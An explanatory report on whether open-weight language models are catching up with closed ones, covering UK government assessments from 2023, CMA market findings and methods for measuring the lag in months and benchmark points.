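# Is the gap between open-weight and closed language models narrowing? The measurements and the UK government's assessments

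## Open-weight models, closed models and the frontier

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, code or actions by repeatedly predicting what should come next. What it can do depends mostly on its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training and that the program applies to a user's input to make each prediction. A model is closed if the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and lets customers send requests to the model, and open-weight if the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. The most capable models have mostly been closed, with open-weight models some months behind. Researchers, investors and governments have been trying to work out how many months behind they are and whether that number is falling.

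A model's weights are stored as a very large file. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. They fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, and 1.4 terabytes even after heavy compression, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on the release. No ordinary home computer can run a model that size. Anyone can download the biggest open-weight models, but running them requires owning or renting many specialised chips. Smaller models need less hardware. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes an 816-billion-weight model running on a pair of high-end Apple desktops.

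### How developers make a model

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer sets the weights at random and trains the program on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The program repeatedly predicts the next token (a fragment of a word), and the training procedure adjusts every weight slightly to make the right token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the program has learned grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, but it is still better at continuing a document than at helping a user.

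Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, and a grader or automatic check scores the attempts. Training then makes the successful behaviour more likely. Developers call this later work post-training.

Post-training can change a model a great deal. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3, released in July 2026, with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives before-and-after results from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs the same tests on many developers' models. The score rose from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests practical work at a computer's command line, and from 47% to 52%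 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The extra training improved the model far more at carrying out tasks than at answering questions. Anyone with the weights of a strong model and enough computing power can start from post-training, without paying for the pre-training.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that has tested advanced models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* attributes progress largely to better algorithms, more and better data, and more compute, meaning the computing power used in training. Progress also depends on skilled people to find the algorithms, choose the data and keep training runs on thousands of chips from failing.

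### Open-weight and open-source

AISI's glossary defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters (weights) are freely available. An open-source model is one whose parameters, code and training data are all freely available. Users can run and modify a model if they have its weights. If they also have the code and training data, they could check what went into the model and, with enough compute, retrain it from scratch. The developer of a closed model releases none of these to the public, and customers typically use the model through an app or a programming interface (API).

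Hardly any of the strongest downloadable models meet the stricter definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition. In *Open Language Models* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds fully open models himself, similarly classes Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu as open-weight developers and reserves "open source" for less powerful research models such as the Allen Institute's OLMo. He also treats openness as a spectrum. Nvidia, for example, publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models.

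Official papers use the term "open-source" more loosely. Even AISI departs from its own glossary. Elsewhere in the same report, it describes open-source models as ones whose parameters and source code people can freely modify and distribute, without mentioning data. Its headline estimate of a four-to-eight-month gap is for "open-source" models, but it must mainly describe open-weight ones, since nearly all the strong downloadable models are open-weight only. In the British government's 2023 papers, too, "open-source" usually means "open-weight".

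The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached by a given date, on a stated measure. An open-weight model could in principle be the frontier model. Developers test models for some time before selling them, so the public frontier can be below the capability of the leading companies' private models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) points out that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier in private.

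### Three borderline cases

**Licence restrictions on large sellers.** Moonshot AI lets anyone use, modify and redistribute Kimi K3 for free, with an exception for companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months from all their business, they need a separate agreement before using the model commercially. Purely internal use is exempt, so a bank with billions in revenue could run Kimi K3 for its own staff for free. The clause was aimed at the big cloud companies, and it seems to have worked. Moonshot sought up to 30% of their revenue from the model, according to Reuters reporting summarised in China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026) reported that Amazon's cloud service began offering Kimi K3 under a revenue-sharing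 deal in September.

Lambert says licences of this sort are not open-source licences. The model is still open-weight, because people can download, run and change it without Moonshot's help. The licence affects the market because Amazon will obey it, but it does very little to prevent misuse, because a criminal who has the file will ignore it.

In October 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a few days after launching a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, places Muse Wonder roughly level with the best models from OpenAI and Google, and Muse Spark Open behind the leading Chinese open-weight models. He thinks Muse Spark Open is probably an existing model, Muse Spark 1.2, with extra safety training. Since one company can release both kinds of model, "open" and "closed" have to describe models, not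 companies. Part of the measured gap also depends on which models developers choose to publish. Meta could immediately move up among open-weight developers by releasing Muse Wonder's weights.

Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) described it that day as "not yet open weights", though Artificial Analysis had already scored it at 55 on its Intelligence Index, three points below the leader. Moonshot released the weights on schedule (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Interconnected noted that Kimi K3 had also been available only on Moonshot's platform at first, from 16 July until the company posted the weights later that month.

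During those twelve days Moonshot could still monitor customers' use and cut off their access, so K3.1 Pro is best counted as closed until 4 November. Raschka uses the date the weights were released and finds the model 64 days behind the first closed model to reach its score. Using the announcement date would give 52 days. Some developers announce a model without setting a date for releasing its weights. When Lambert wrote in mid-October, Mistral, a French company, had published scores for its Large 4 model and promised the weights but had not released them, so that model was also best counted as closed at the time.

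### Who leads in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, the leading closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, with 368 points on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which Raschka used to compare models across time. The leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. The leading American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, with 323. Anthropic's main rivals in closed models are OpenAI (the GPT-6 series), Google (Gemini 4) and now Meta.

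Most of the strong open-weight developers are Chinese, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Xiaomi and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), which makes the GLM models. Lambert reckoned in October that more than twenty Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western one, leaving aside Muse Spark Open and a first model from the American start-up Reflection. That has begun to change quickly. On 15 October Meta announced Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model, and Ergo had passed it by the beginning of December.

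### Why anyone counts the months

Buyers weigh capability against price. At launch Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored three points higher. Customers who don't need the latest capability may see little reason to pay double. Competitors and investors care about the effect on profits. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the fear that open models will stay good enough, at a fraction of the cost, to turn models into a commodity and ruin the leading laboratories' margins. A laboratory would have little time to earn back the cost of a new model with a lead of three months, but plenty with a lead of two years. Governments care about control. The developer of a closed model can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. Once weights are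 public, they cannot be recalled, and users can remove the safeguards quickly and cheaply, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. The lag is therefore roughly how much warning a government gets between first seeing a dangerous capability in a closed model and finding it in one that anyone can download. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have already tested whether Kimi K3 could attack a simulated company network, TechInformed reported, and Moonshot released the weights afterwards.

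### What "is it narrowing?" leaves open

Whether the gap between open-weight and closed models is narrowing may depend on the unit of measurement (months or test-score points), the tests used, and the starting date of the comparison.

The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same day, and the lag is the distance between them in time. The two can change differently because the frontier does not advance at a constant speed. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Open-weight models* page reports that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average eight points, or four months, behind. This implies that the frontier was advancing by about two points a month. If it sped up to four points a month and open-weight models stayed eight points behind, the lag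 would fall to two months. Someone could then accurately report that the gap had halved, even though the score gap had not changed.

The choice of test matters about as much. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag is for general capability. The group found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, and about seven months on a test of reasoning from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results are just as uneven. It came within three points of the top on the Intelligence Index, yet 问舟 reports it in 13th place on Agent Arena, a ranking drawn from more than 17,500 of its working sessions with real users. In Moonshot's own comparison, it beat GPT-6 Astra and narrowly trailed Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but scored 30 points below GPT-6 Astra on a scientific version of the test.

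Whether the gap seems to be narrowing also depends on the starting date, as Raschka's figures for individual models show. Each figure gives the lag on the day the model's weights were released. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026, so the lag halved between those releases. But Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in July 2024, and measured from then, the lag has barely changed. AISI judged that the gap had narrowed over the year and a half to January 2025, and that the trend after that depended on the test. Epoch AI's average lag rose slightly, from about three months in its October 2025 analysis to four in May 2026.

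## What the UK government concluded in 2023

On 25 October 2023, the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper with two annexes, to inform talks at the international AI safety summit it was preparing to host at Bletchley Park. Each annex has one paragraph on whether open-source models (in practice, open-weight ones) would catch up with closed ones.

None of this was official policy, and the discussion paper carries a disclaimer saying so. Its eight outside reviewers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, commented on the paper but did not endorse its contents.

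The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises UK ministers, produced *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* after consulting more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. The named contributors come mostly from universities and the big laboratories. Seven worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. OpenAI, Anthropic and Stability AI, which released its models openly, had one each. Meta had none, and neither did any Chinese company. In its discussion of forecasts of human-level AI, GO-Science warned that commercial incentives were highly likely to influence what industry figures said. The same caution applies to a forecast that the closed laboratories would stay ahead.

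The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* is shorter and reads like an intelligence briefing. It draws on intelligence assessments, research and expert views, and names no contributors.

### The two judgements

GO-Science reported that the "balance of opinion" among its experts was that "open-source models would not catch up with the Frontier labs" (Annex A, paragraph 53). The government's own assessment was that open models had mostly lagged behind so far and would "almost certainly improve", but were "highly unlikely to be more capable than leading commercial frontier models by 2025" (Annex B, paragraph 4).

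Both annexes print the yardstick that British intelligence analysts use to turn such phrases into numbers:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The government was at least 95% sure that open models would improve, and gave them a 10–20% chance of overtaking the best commercial models by 2025. It did not use "remote chance", the yardstick's term for things that almost never happen.

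Annex A's main judgement has no probability attached, because "balance of opinion" is not a term on the yardstick. GO-Science did not report how many experts answered the question or how they split, and the phrase could describe a split of 26 to 24 or 45 to 5. GO-Science used "almost certain" only for the claim that open models would continue to improve. In the executive summary, however, it wrote that open-source models "will almost certainly improve behind the Frontier". Someone who read only the summary might think GO-Science was 95% sure that they would stay behind, but paragraph 53 doesn't support that reading.

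The annexes' predictions also concerned different events. Annex A's was about whether open models would catch up with the best closed ones, and Annex B's was about whether they would be more capable. If an open model had exactly matched the best closed one in 2025, the experts in Annex A would have been wrong, but Annex B's assessment would have stood.

### Why the experts expected open models to stay behind

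GO-Science gave the experts' reasons only as "the reasons above", meaning the preceding dozen paragraphs on who can build and control frontier AI. The argument there starts with the cost of training larger models. Researchers had found that models improved predictably as developers trained them with more compute and data (the "scaling laws"), so anyone who wanted the best model had good reason to train a bigger one. According to the discussion paper, the compute used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million in a decade. Developing one of the most capable models cost tens of millions of pounds, and the government expected this to reach hundreds of millions or even billions soon. Although each unit of compute was getting cheaper, GO-Science expected the total cost of a leading model to rise because the frontier laboratories planned to use about ten times as much compute for their next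 models.

Few organisations could pay that. Universities and open-source communities generally could not afford their own computing resources, and even running or fine-tuning an existing open model took more compute than an average academic group had. Start-ups without large backers had similar difficulty, though GO-Science noted that some planned to pool their compute and others had raised notable sums.

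Chips and data might also run short. The semiconductor supply chain depended on a few companies and was vulnerable to disruption. One estimate was that demand for high-quality text would exceed supply by 2026, and copyright lawsuits could further restrict access to it. The experts did not expect either shortage to hold back the next generation of models, but thought both could matter later. On skills, Annex B shows that academic teams working alone built 13 of the 20 notable AI systems of 2014 but none of the 21 in 2022, when industry built 20.

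GO-Science judged it "highly likely" (80–90%) that a select few companies would develop the frontier models in the near term. The discussion paper adds that the leaders might pull further ahead because they can train on data from their many users and use their own AI systems to speed up their research.

All this supports a conclusion about who can build a frontier model. The conclusion that "open models will not catch up" also depends on the few companies able to build such models keeping the weights to themselves. GO-Science observed that the companies dominating the market were "largely releasing closed-access models", but it gave no argument that they would all continue to do so. This is the weakest point in the reasoning, because open models would reach the frontier if just one rich company published its best model, however poor the universities are.

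### The exceptions in the same paragraphs

GO-Science recognised this problem, at least partly. Right after reporting the balance of opinion, it said that Meta had the resources to compete with the other frontier companies and was still releasing open models "of greater scale and capability". It gave the example of Llama 2, which Meta had published that July. Meta was also one of the four companies GO-Science had listed as likely frontier developers, alongside OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

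Another exception was a method that delivered similar performance with much less compute. The discussion paper cites research that found better algorithms had roughly halved compute requirements each year. At that rate, and with chip prices unchanged, a training run that cost £40 million in 2023 would cost about £5 million in 2026.

Better algorithms help leaders as well as followers. Suppose the budget needed to match a given model halves every year, and a follower has an eighth of the leader's budget and equally good algorithms. The follower can match the leader's model after three halvings, so it is three years behind. The lag stays at three years as long as the ratio between the two budgets stays the same, and it grows if the leader's budget grows faster. In this simple model, more efficient methods shorten the lag only if the follower finds them first or if extra spending stops improving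 the leader's models much. GO-Science pointed to something like the first possibility when it wrote that innovations might come from open-source models developed in industry, academia or elsewhere, or from new combinations of existing models.

GO-Science also acknowledged that fine-tuning widened access to frontier capabilities, since it spares a developer the cost of pre-training. The discussion paper describes a more aggressive version, in which the developers of Alpaca, an open model, trained it on responses from OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is now usually called distillation. The government cited it as a weakness of controlled access, since selling a model's answers may let others reproduce some of its capabilities, and Alpaca lacked GPT-3.5's safety features. Annex A does not list distillation among the ways open models might catch up.

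The last exception was for specialised models. Developers could train a model on data from one application, and it would perform very well there but poorly elsewhere. This was a smaller concession than the others because the government defined frontier AI as general-purpose, so a model that excelled only at reading legal contracts would not count.

### The competition regulator was less sure

A month before the annexes appeared, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, published its own review of the market, *AI Foundation Models* (2023). The review followed four months of work and discussions with more than 70 developers, businesses, academics and other organisations. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. They include GPT-4, Llama 2, image generators and some scientific models. The CMA wanted to know whether a handful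 of firms would come to control them.

Of the 160 foundation models that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) listed in August 2023, 68 were open, by which the CMA mainly meant that the public could get the weights. Developers kept another 60 entirely in-house and gave limited access to 31, for example through a programming interface. This report counts both of these groups as closed, so closed models outnumbered open ones by 91 to 68. The remaining model has no classification.

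The best closed models still scored well above Llama 2. The CMA collected published scores on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. GPT-4 led with 86.4%, followed by Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 at just over 78%. The largest version of Llama 2 scored 68.9%, about level with OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 at 70.0% and 17.5 points behind GPT-4. Fine-tuning had not helped much on this test, since Stability AI's Stable Beluga 2, a fine-tuned Llama 2, scored 68.8%. These comparisons are rough because most of the figures came from the developers, and Anthropic had Claude 2 reason step by step before answering.

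The CMA agreed that open models were generally smaller and less capable than the best closed ones. But it described the extent and implications of the gap as "still uncertain" and declined to predict whether it would last. It was also wary of optimistic evidence, such as the claim by Vicuna's developers that their model, with 13 billion weights, had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The CMA pointed out that developers tend to choose measures that make their models look good.

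Annex A largely assumes that most leading firms will keep their models closed, while the CMA examined what might make firms start or stop releasing weights. It was unsure whether investors would keep funding models that anyone could download for free. One prominent contributor of open models had told the CMA that it intended to stop developing foundation models altogether. Companies might also release open models to attract developers and then close later ones, as the US Federal Trade Commission had warned that June. Meta had published weights but kept some control through its licences. It allowed only research use of the original LLaMA. It permitted commercial use of Llama 2, but not by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and it barred everyone from using the model's outputs to improve other language models. There were also signs of greater openness, since OpenAI had reportedly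 announced plans for an open model.

The CMA also asked whether open models needed to match closed ones to compete with them. A model some way behind the frontier might be good enough for sorting customer reviews or writing product descriptions.

### Open models in the scenarios for 2030

Annex A also contains five scenarios for 2030, which differ on open models much more than paragraph 53 would suggest. GO-Science later published longer versions in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) and scored each from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for access to AI.

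| Scenario | Access score | Open-source and smaller developers by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unpredictable advanced AI | 5 | Open-source developers make the breakthrough to autonomous agents |
| 2. AI disrupts the workforce | 1 | Technology giants control access, and smaller developers lack the resources to compete |
| 3. AI "Wild West" | 5 | Open-source developers compete alongside start-ups and large laboratories in many countries |
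| 4. Advanced AI on a knife edge | 1 | Open-source developers are far behind a closed system that its owner calls artificial general intelligence |
| 5. AI disappoints | 1 | Smaller developers catch up because the leaders slow down |

The first scenario illustrates the exception about cheaper methods. In it, a chip shortage slows the big laboratories while open-source developers, joined by well-known defectors from those laboratories, work on linking many AI systems and tools, which takes less compute and data. This gives them highly capable agents in the late 2020s, and the laboratories have to rush to adopt the idea.

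The fourth scenario matches the argument of paragraphs 41 to 53. Architectural breakthroughs and growing supplies of compute and data produce a system that can do almost any cognitive task, its developer does not publish the weights, and the open-source community is "nowhere near the level of capability of the Frontier labs". In the fifth, persistent errors and a shortage of good data slow the leaders, giving others a chance to catch up. GO-Science referred to "smaller scale developers" in this scenario but did not specify that their models would be open, which may be why it still scores only 1 for access.

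GO-Science built the scenarios from five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. It discarded the implausible or incoherent ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to find the five most diverse and informative. The scenarios are not forecasts, and GO-Science attached no probabilities to them, so an open-source breakthrough in one of the five doesn't imply a 20% chance. But GO-Science did consider it plausible enough that ministers should test their policies against it.

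By 2026 the government considered the question even less settled. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which replaced the earlier scenarios, lists the performance of open systems relative to closed ones among its uncertainties. It includes a scenario called "Open Frontier", in which AI is widely accessible and progress at the frontier has slowed. GO-Science still expected a few companies to dominate the frontier and many less advanced capabilities to become cheap and widely available.

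### What nobody defined

The glossary in Annex A does not include "open-source". The discussion paper comes closer to defining it with its description of "open release", which matches what is now usually called open-weight.

"Catch up" is harder to interpret because GO-Science set no date or test for it. GO-Science also didn't say how close an open model had to come, or whether it had to match the frontier on everything or only on average. It wrote of catching up with the "Frontier labs", not with their models, and it had counted Meta as one of those labs. If Meta had published the best model in the world, open models would have reached the frontier in the ordinary sense, but the phrase could be read literally to mean that a frontier lab had only caught up with its peers. Annex B's phrase "leading commercial frontier models" raises a similar problem, since Meta is also a commercial company.

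The government's definition of "frontier" can be read in two ways. It covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and "today" could mean October 2023 or whenever the definition is applied. On the first reading, an open model could join the frontier by matching GPT-4, however far closed models had advanced by then. On the second, it would have to match the best models at the time, which is much harder. The second reading makes more sense of paragraph 53, because hardly anyone who expected open models to improve would have doubted that they would eventually match GPT-4.

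"By 2025" could mean any of three deadlines, and the choice affects which models belong in the comparison. Taken literally, it means before the start of 2025, about 14 months after publication. Elsewhere in Annex B the government wrote of "the next 18 months", which would end around April 2025. The annex's stated horizon, "to 2025", could include all of that year, which would put the deadline about 26 months after publication.

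In the annexes, GO-Science thought that a few companies besides its four frontier developers were likely to enter the market within 18 months, and suggested Amazon and Apple. All six are American or American-owned. GO-Science did not name DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or any other Chinese developer, although Chinese companies now make most of the strong open-weight models. Its closest reference was the "Wild West" scenario, in which authoritarian states release some of the most advanced models. The CMA had already listed five models from Tsinghua University in Beijing, four of them open. One of the five was GLM-130B, an early member of the family that Zhipu now develops.

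Neither annex estimates the size of the gap in 2023, in months or in points, and the government made its prediction about open and closed models without an agreed way to measure the gap. Annex B mentions a "lack of consensus on how to measure and compare performance of AI models", and GO-Science reported that experts disagreed about how to measure progress.

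## How to calculate the lag and what can distort it

Since 2023, researchers have arrived at much the same method of calculating the lag, but they make different choices along the way, and those choices can change the answer by months. The steps are:

1. Choose the models. List closed and open-weight models separately, going by what the developer did with each model's weights. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models but offers Qwen3.7-Max only through an API. Anyone who counted that model as open would find an open model matching Google's Gemini 3 Pro in May 2026, about two months too early.
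2. Choose a scale that covers the models on both lists.
3. Fix the release dates. An open-weight model's date is the day its weights went up, and a closed model's is the day customers could first use it. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 but released it on 16 April 2025. On the scale used below, o3 was one of the first closed models to reach the level of DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model of 1 December 2025. DeepSeek was seven and a half months behind by o3's release date, and more than eleven by its announcement date.
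4. Pair each open-weight model with the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the days between the two releases.
5. Average the results, either over releases or over days. Averaging over releases gives the typical lag of open models when they come out. Averaging over days usually gives a longer lag, because the best open model falls another day behind every day until a better one replaces it.
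6. Work out how far the answer would move if the scores were slightly wrong.

### The scales

Epoch AI's *interpreting eci* puts the useful life of a benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) at one to three years, after which the best models get nearly everything right. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may therefore have no informative test in common, so a single test may not work for the whole comparison.

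The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this with item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method estimates the ability of every pupil and the difficulty of every question at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to AI, with models as the pupils and whole benchmarks as the questions. They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

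$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model half a unit above the difficulty scores 73% if the slope is 2, and 88% if the slope is 4. A steep benchmark separates similar models well, but it goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved over a small range of capability.

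The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. This works even though most models have taken only a few of the benchmarks, because models that took several make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. If an old model took only an easy benchmark and a new one only a hard benchmark, the results of a third model that took both indicate how much harder the second benchmark is. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

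The equation determines where models and benchmarks sit relative to each other, but not the scale's zero or unit. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of AI evaluations in academic papers, explains that Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Twenty points is therefore the progress between those two models, released in June 2024 and August 2025.

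Two models with equal ECI scores may be months apart on a particular task, because a single score hides specialisation. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, and to fall short on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a simpler measure, a weighted average of scores on a set of hard tests. Artificial Analysis has to replace tests as models master them, so scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. The top score fell from 60 in June 2026 to 58 in October, almost certainly because the tests had become harder.

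Measuring the lag over several years requires scoring every model, including old ones, on the same version of the index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses version 4.1. The models of 2023 all score near the bottom on today's hard tests, and their order there is partly noise. The paper had to exclude Solar Mini, an early model, because the index placed it above stronger contemporaries such as Llama 2.

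For most language models, the choice between an average and an item response model may not matter much. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) fitted an item response model to 40 of Artificial Analysis's measures. The resulting capability estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 with the firm's own index.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to picture, the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve of success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

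Time horizons grow by multiplication, so a gap between them is best expressed as a ratio. Going from one hour to two is the same step as going from eight to sixteen. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with capability ($R^2=0.85$). Using the two anchor models to convert their units, I calculate that the horizon doubles with about every 4.5 ECI points.

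An eight-point gap would then mean that the best closed model can handle tasks about three and a half times as long as the best open model can.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, rely on users' votes. On sites such as Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. If the models have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected share of votes for A is

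$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of the votes. Elo compares models with each other instead of with a test. *Models*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, treats such paired comparisons as a separate family from item response theory, though both use the same S-shaped curve. The ratings reflect what users like, including tone and layout, and many users ask questions too easy to separate the best models.

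A point represents a different amount on each of these scales. *Frontier Lag* matched 12 ECI points to 94.7 Elo points and 5.0 Intelligence Index points to set equivalent thresholds on three of them. At that rate, a three-point gap on the Intelligence Index is about as large as a seven-point gap on the ECI. Converting each gap into months puts them in the same unit.

### Three ways to define the gap

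Let $S_c$ and $T_c$ be the score and release date of a closed model $c$, and $S_o$ and $D_o$ those of an open-weight model $o$. The score gap on date $t$ is the best closed score so far minus the best open score so far:

$$G(t)=\max_{T_c\le t}S_c-\max_{D_o\le t}S_o$$

The backward-looking lag of an open model is the time since a closed model first reached its level:

$$L(o)=D_o-\min\{T_c:S_c\ge S_o\}$$

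The time to match for a closed model is how long it took an open model to reach its level:

$$M(c)=\min\{D_o:S_o\ge S_c\}-T_c$$

$M$ is the warning time that matters to governments, but nobody can calculate it for a new closed model until an open model matches it. Researchers can calculate $L$ on the day an open model comes out, because $L$ depends only on past releases.

Averaging $M$ over only the closed models that already have a match makes the lag look too short. Suppose open developers match half of all closed models after four months and the other half after ten, so the true average is seven. Among closed models released in the past nine months, none of the slower half has been matched yet, so the average for those with a match is four months. A chart of these averages would show the gap narrowing in recent months whenever it was drawn, even if the true lag had stayed the same.

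Researchers can avoid this by using $L$ instead, or by leaving out closed models too recent for open-weight models to have had a fair chance of matching them. They can also use survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for trials in which some patients are still alive at the end. If a closed model has gone unmatched for six months, this method counts its lag as "at least six months" instead of discarding it.

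### A worked example with Kimi K2.6

Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. The table gives the ECI scores of Kimi K2.6 and the models relevant to its lag, from two sets of Epoch AI data. The first set accompanied an analysis covering the period up to 28 May 2026, and the second dates from 1 September. Brackets show each score's uncertainty interval.

| Model | Type | Released | Score in May | Score in September |
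|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 (146.4–157.6) | 150.0 (fixed) |
| GPT-5 Pro | Closed | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.2 (146.9–157.7) | 150.3 (148.9–152.5) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.5 (150.8–161.4) | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Closed | 5 Mar 2026 | 157.7 (155.1–165.4) | 158.6 (156.1–161.2) |
| GLM-5.1 | Open | 7 Apr 2026 | 149.9 (147.6–157.1) | 150.9 (149.3–152.0) |
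| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 20 Apr 2026 | 151.6 (148.4–159.3) | 151.0 (149.4–152.6) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Closed | 23 Apr 2026 | 159.4 (155.8–167.5) | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) |

The backward-looking lag is the time between an open model's release and the earlier release of the first closed model to reach its score. Kimi K2.6's May score was 151.6. GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which scored 149.7, all fall short of that. The first closed model to reach it was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released 153 days before Kimi K2.6, so the lag is five months.

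Kimi K2.6 was also the first open model to match GPT-5, making GPT-5's time to match 256 days, or more than eight months. GLM-5.1 had fallen 0.06 points short two weeks earlier.

Five months and eight months are both correct. They differ by the 103 days between the releases of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, when the closed frontier hardly moved. The eight months count from GPT-5's release at the start of that pause, while the five months, Kimi K2.6's lag, count from Gemini 3 Pro's release at the end. Because the frontier advances in jumps, an open model that scores slightly above a level where the frontier paused can have a much shorter measured lag than one that scores slightly below it.

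The score gap on 20 April was 6.1 points, measured from GPT-5.4 Pro, the best closed model at the time. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to nearly eight points.

With the September scores, Kimi K2.6's lag is still five months. But GLM-5.1 now beats GPT-5, so the date GPT-5 was first matched moves to 7 April, and the time taken to match it shortens to exactly eight months. The score gap changes more. Kimi K2.6 is now 7.6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro and 10.7 behind GPT-5.5 Pro. The models were the same, so presumably only the collection of test results had changed.

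### How close counts as a match?

The uncertainty intervals make it unclear which closed model an open model should be paired with. If Kimi K2.6's true score in the May data were at the bottom of its interval, 148.4, the first closed model to reach it would be GPT-5, and the lag would be more than eight months. If it were at the top, 159.3, Kimi K2.6 would have been ahead of every closed model on sale that day. The September interval is narrower but still allows a lag of anywhere from five months to more than eight.

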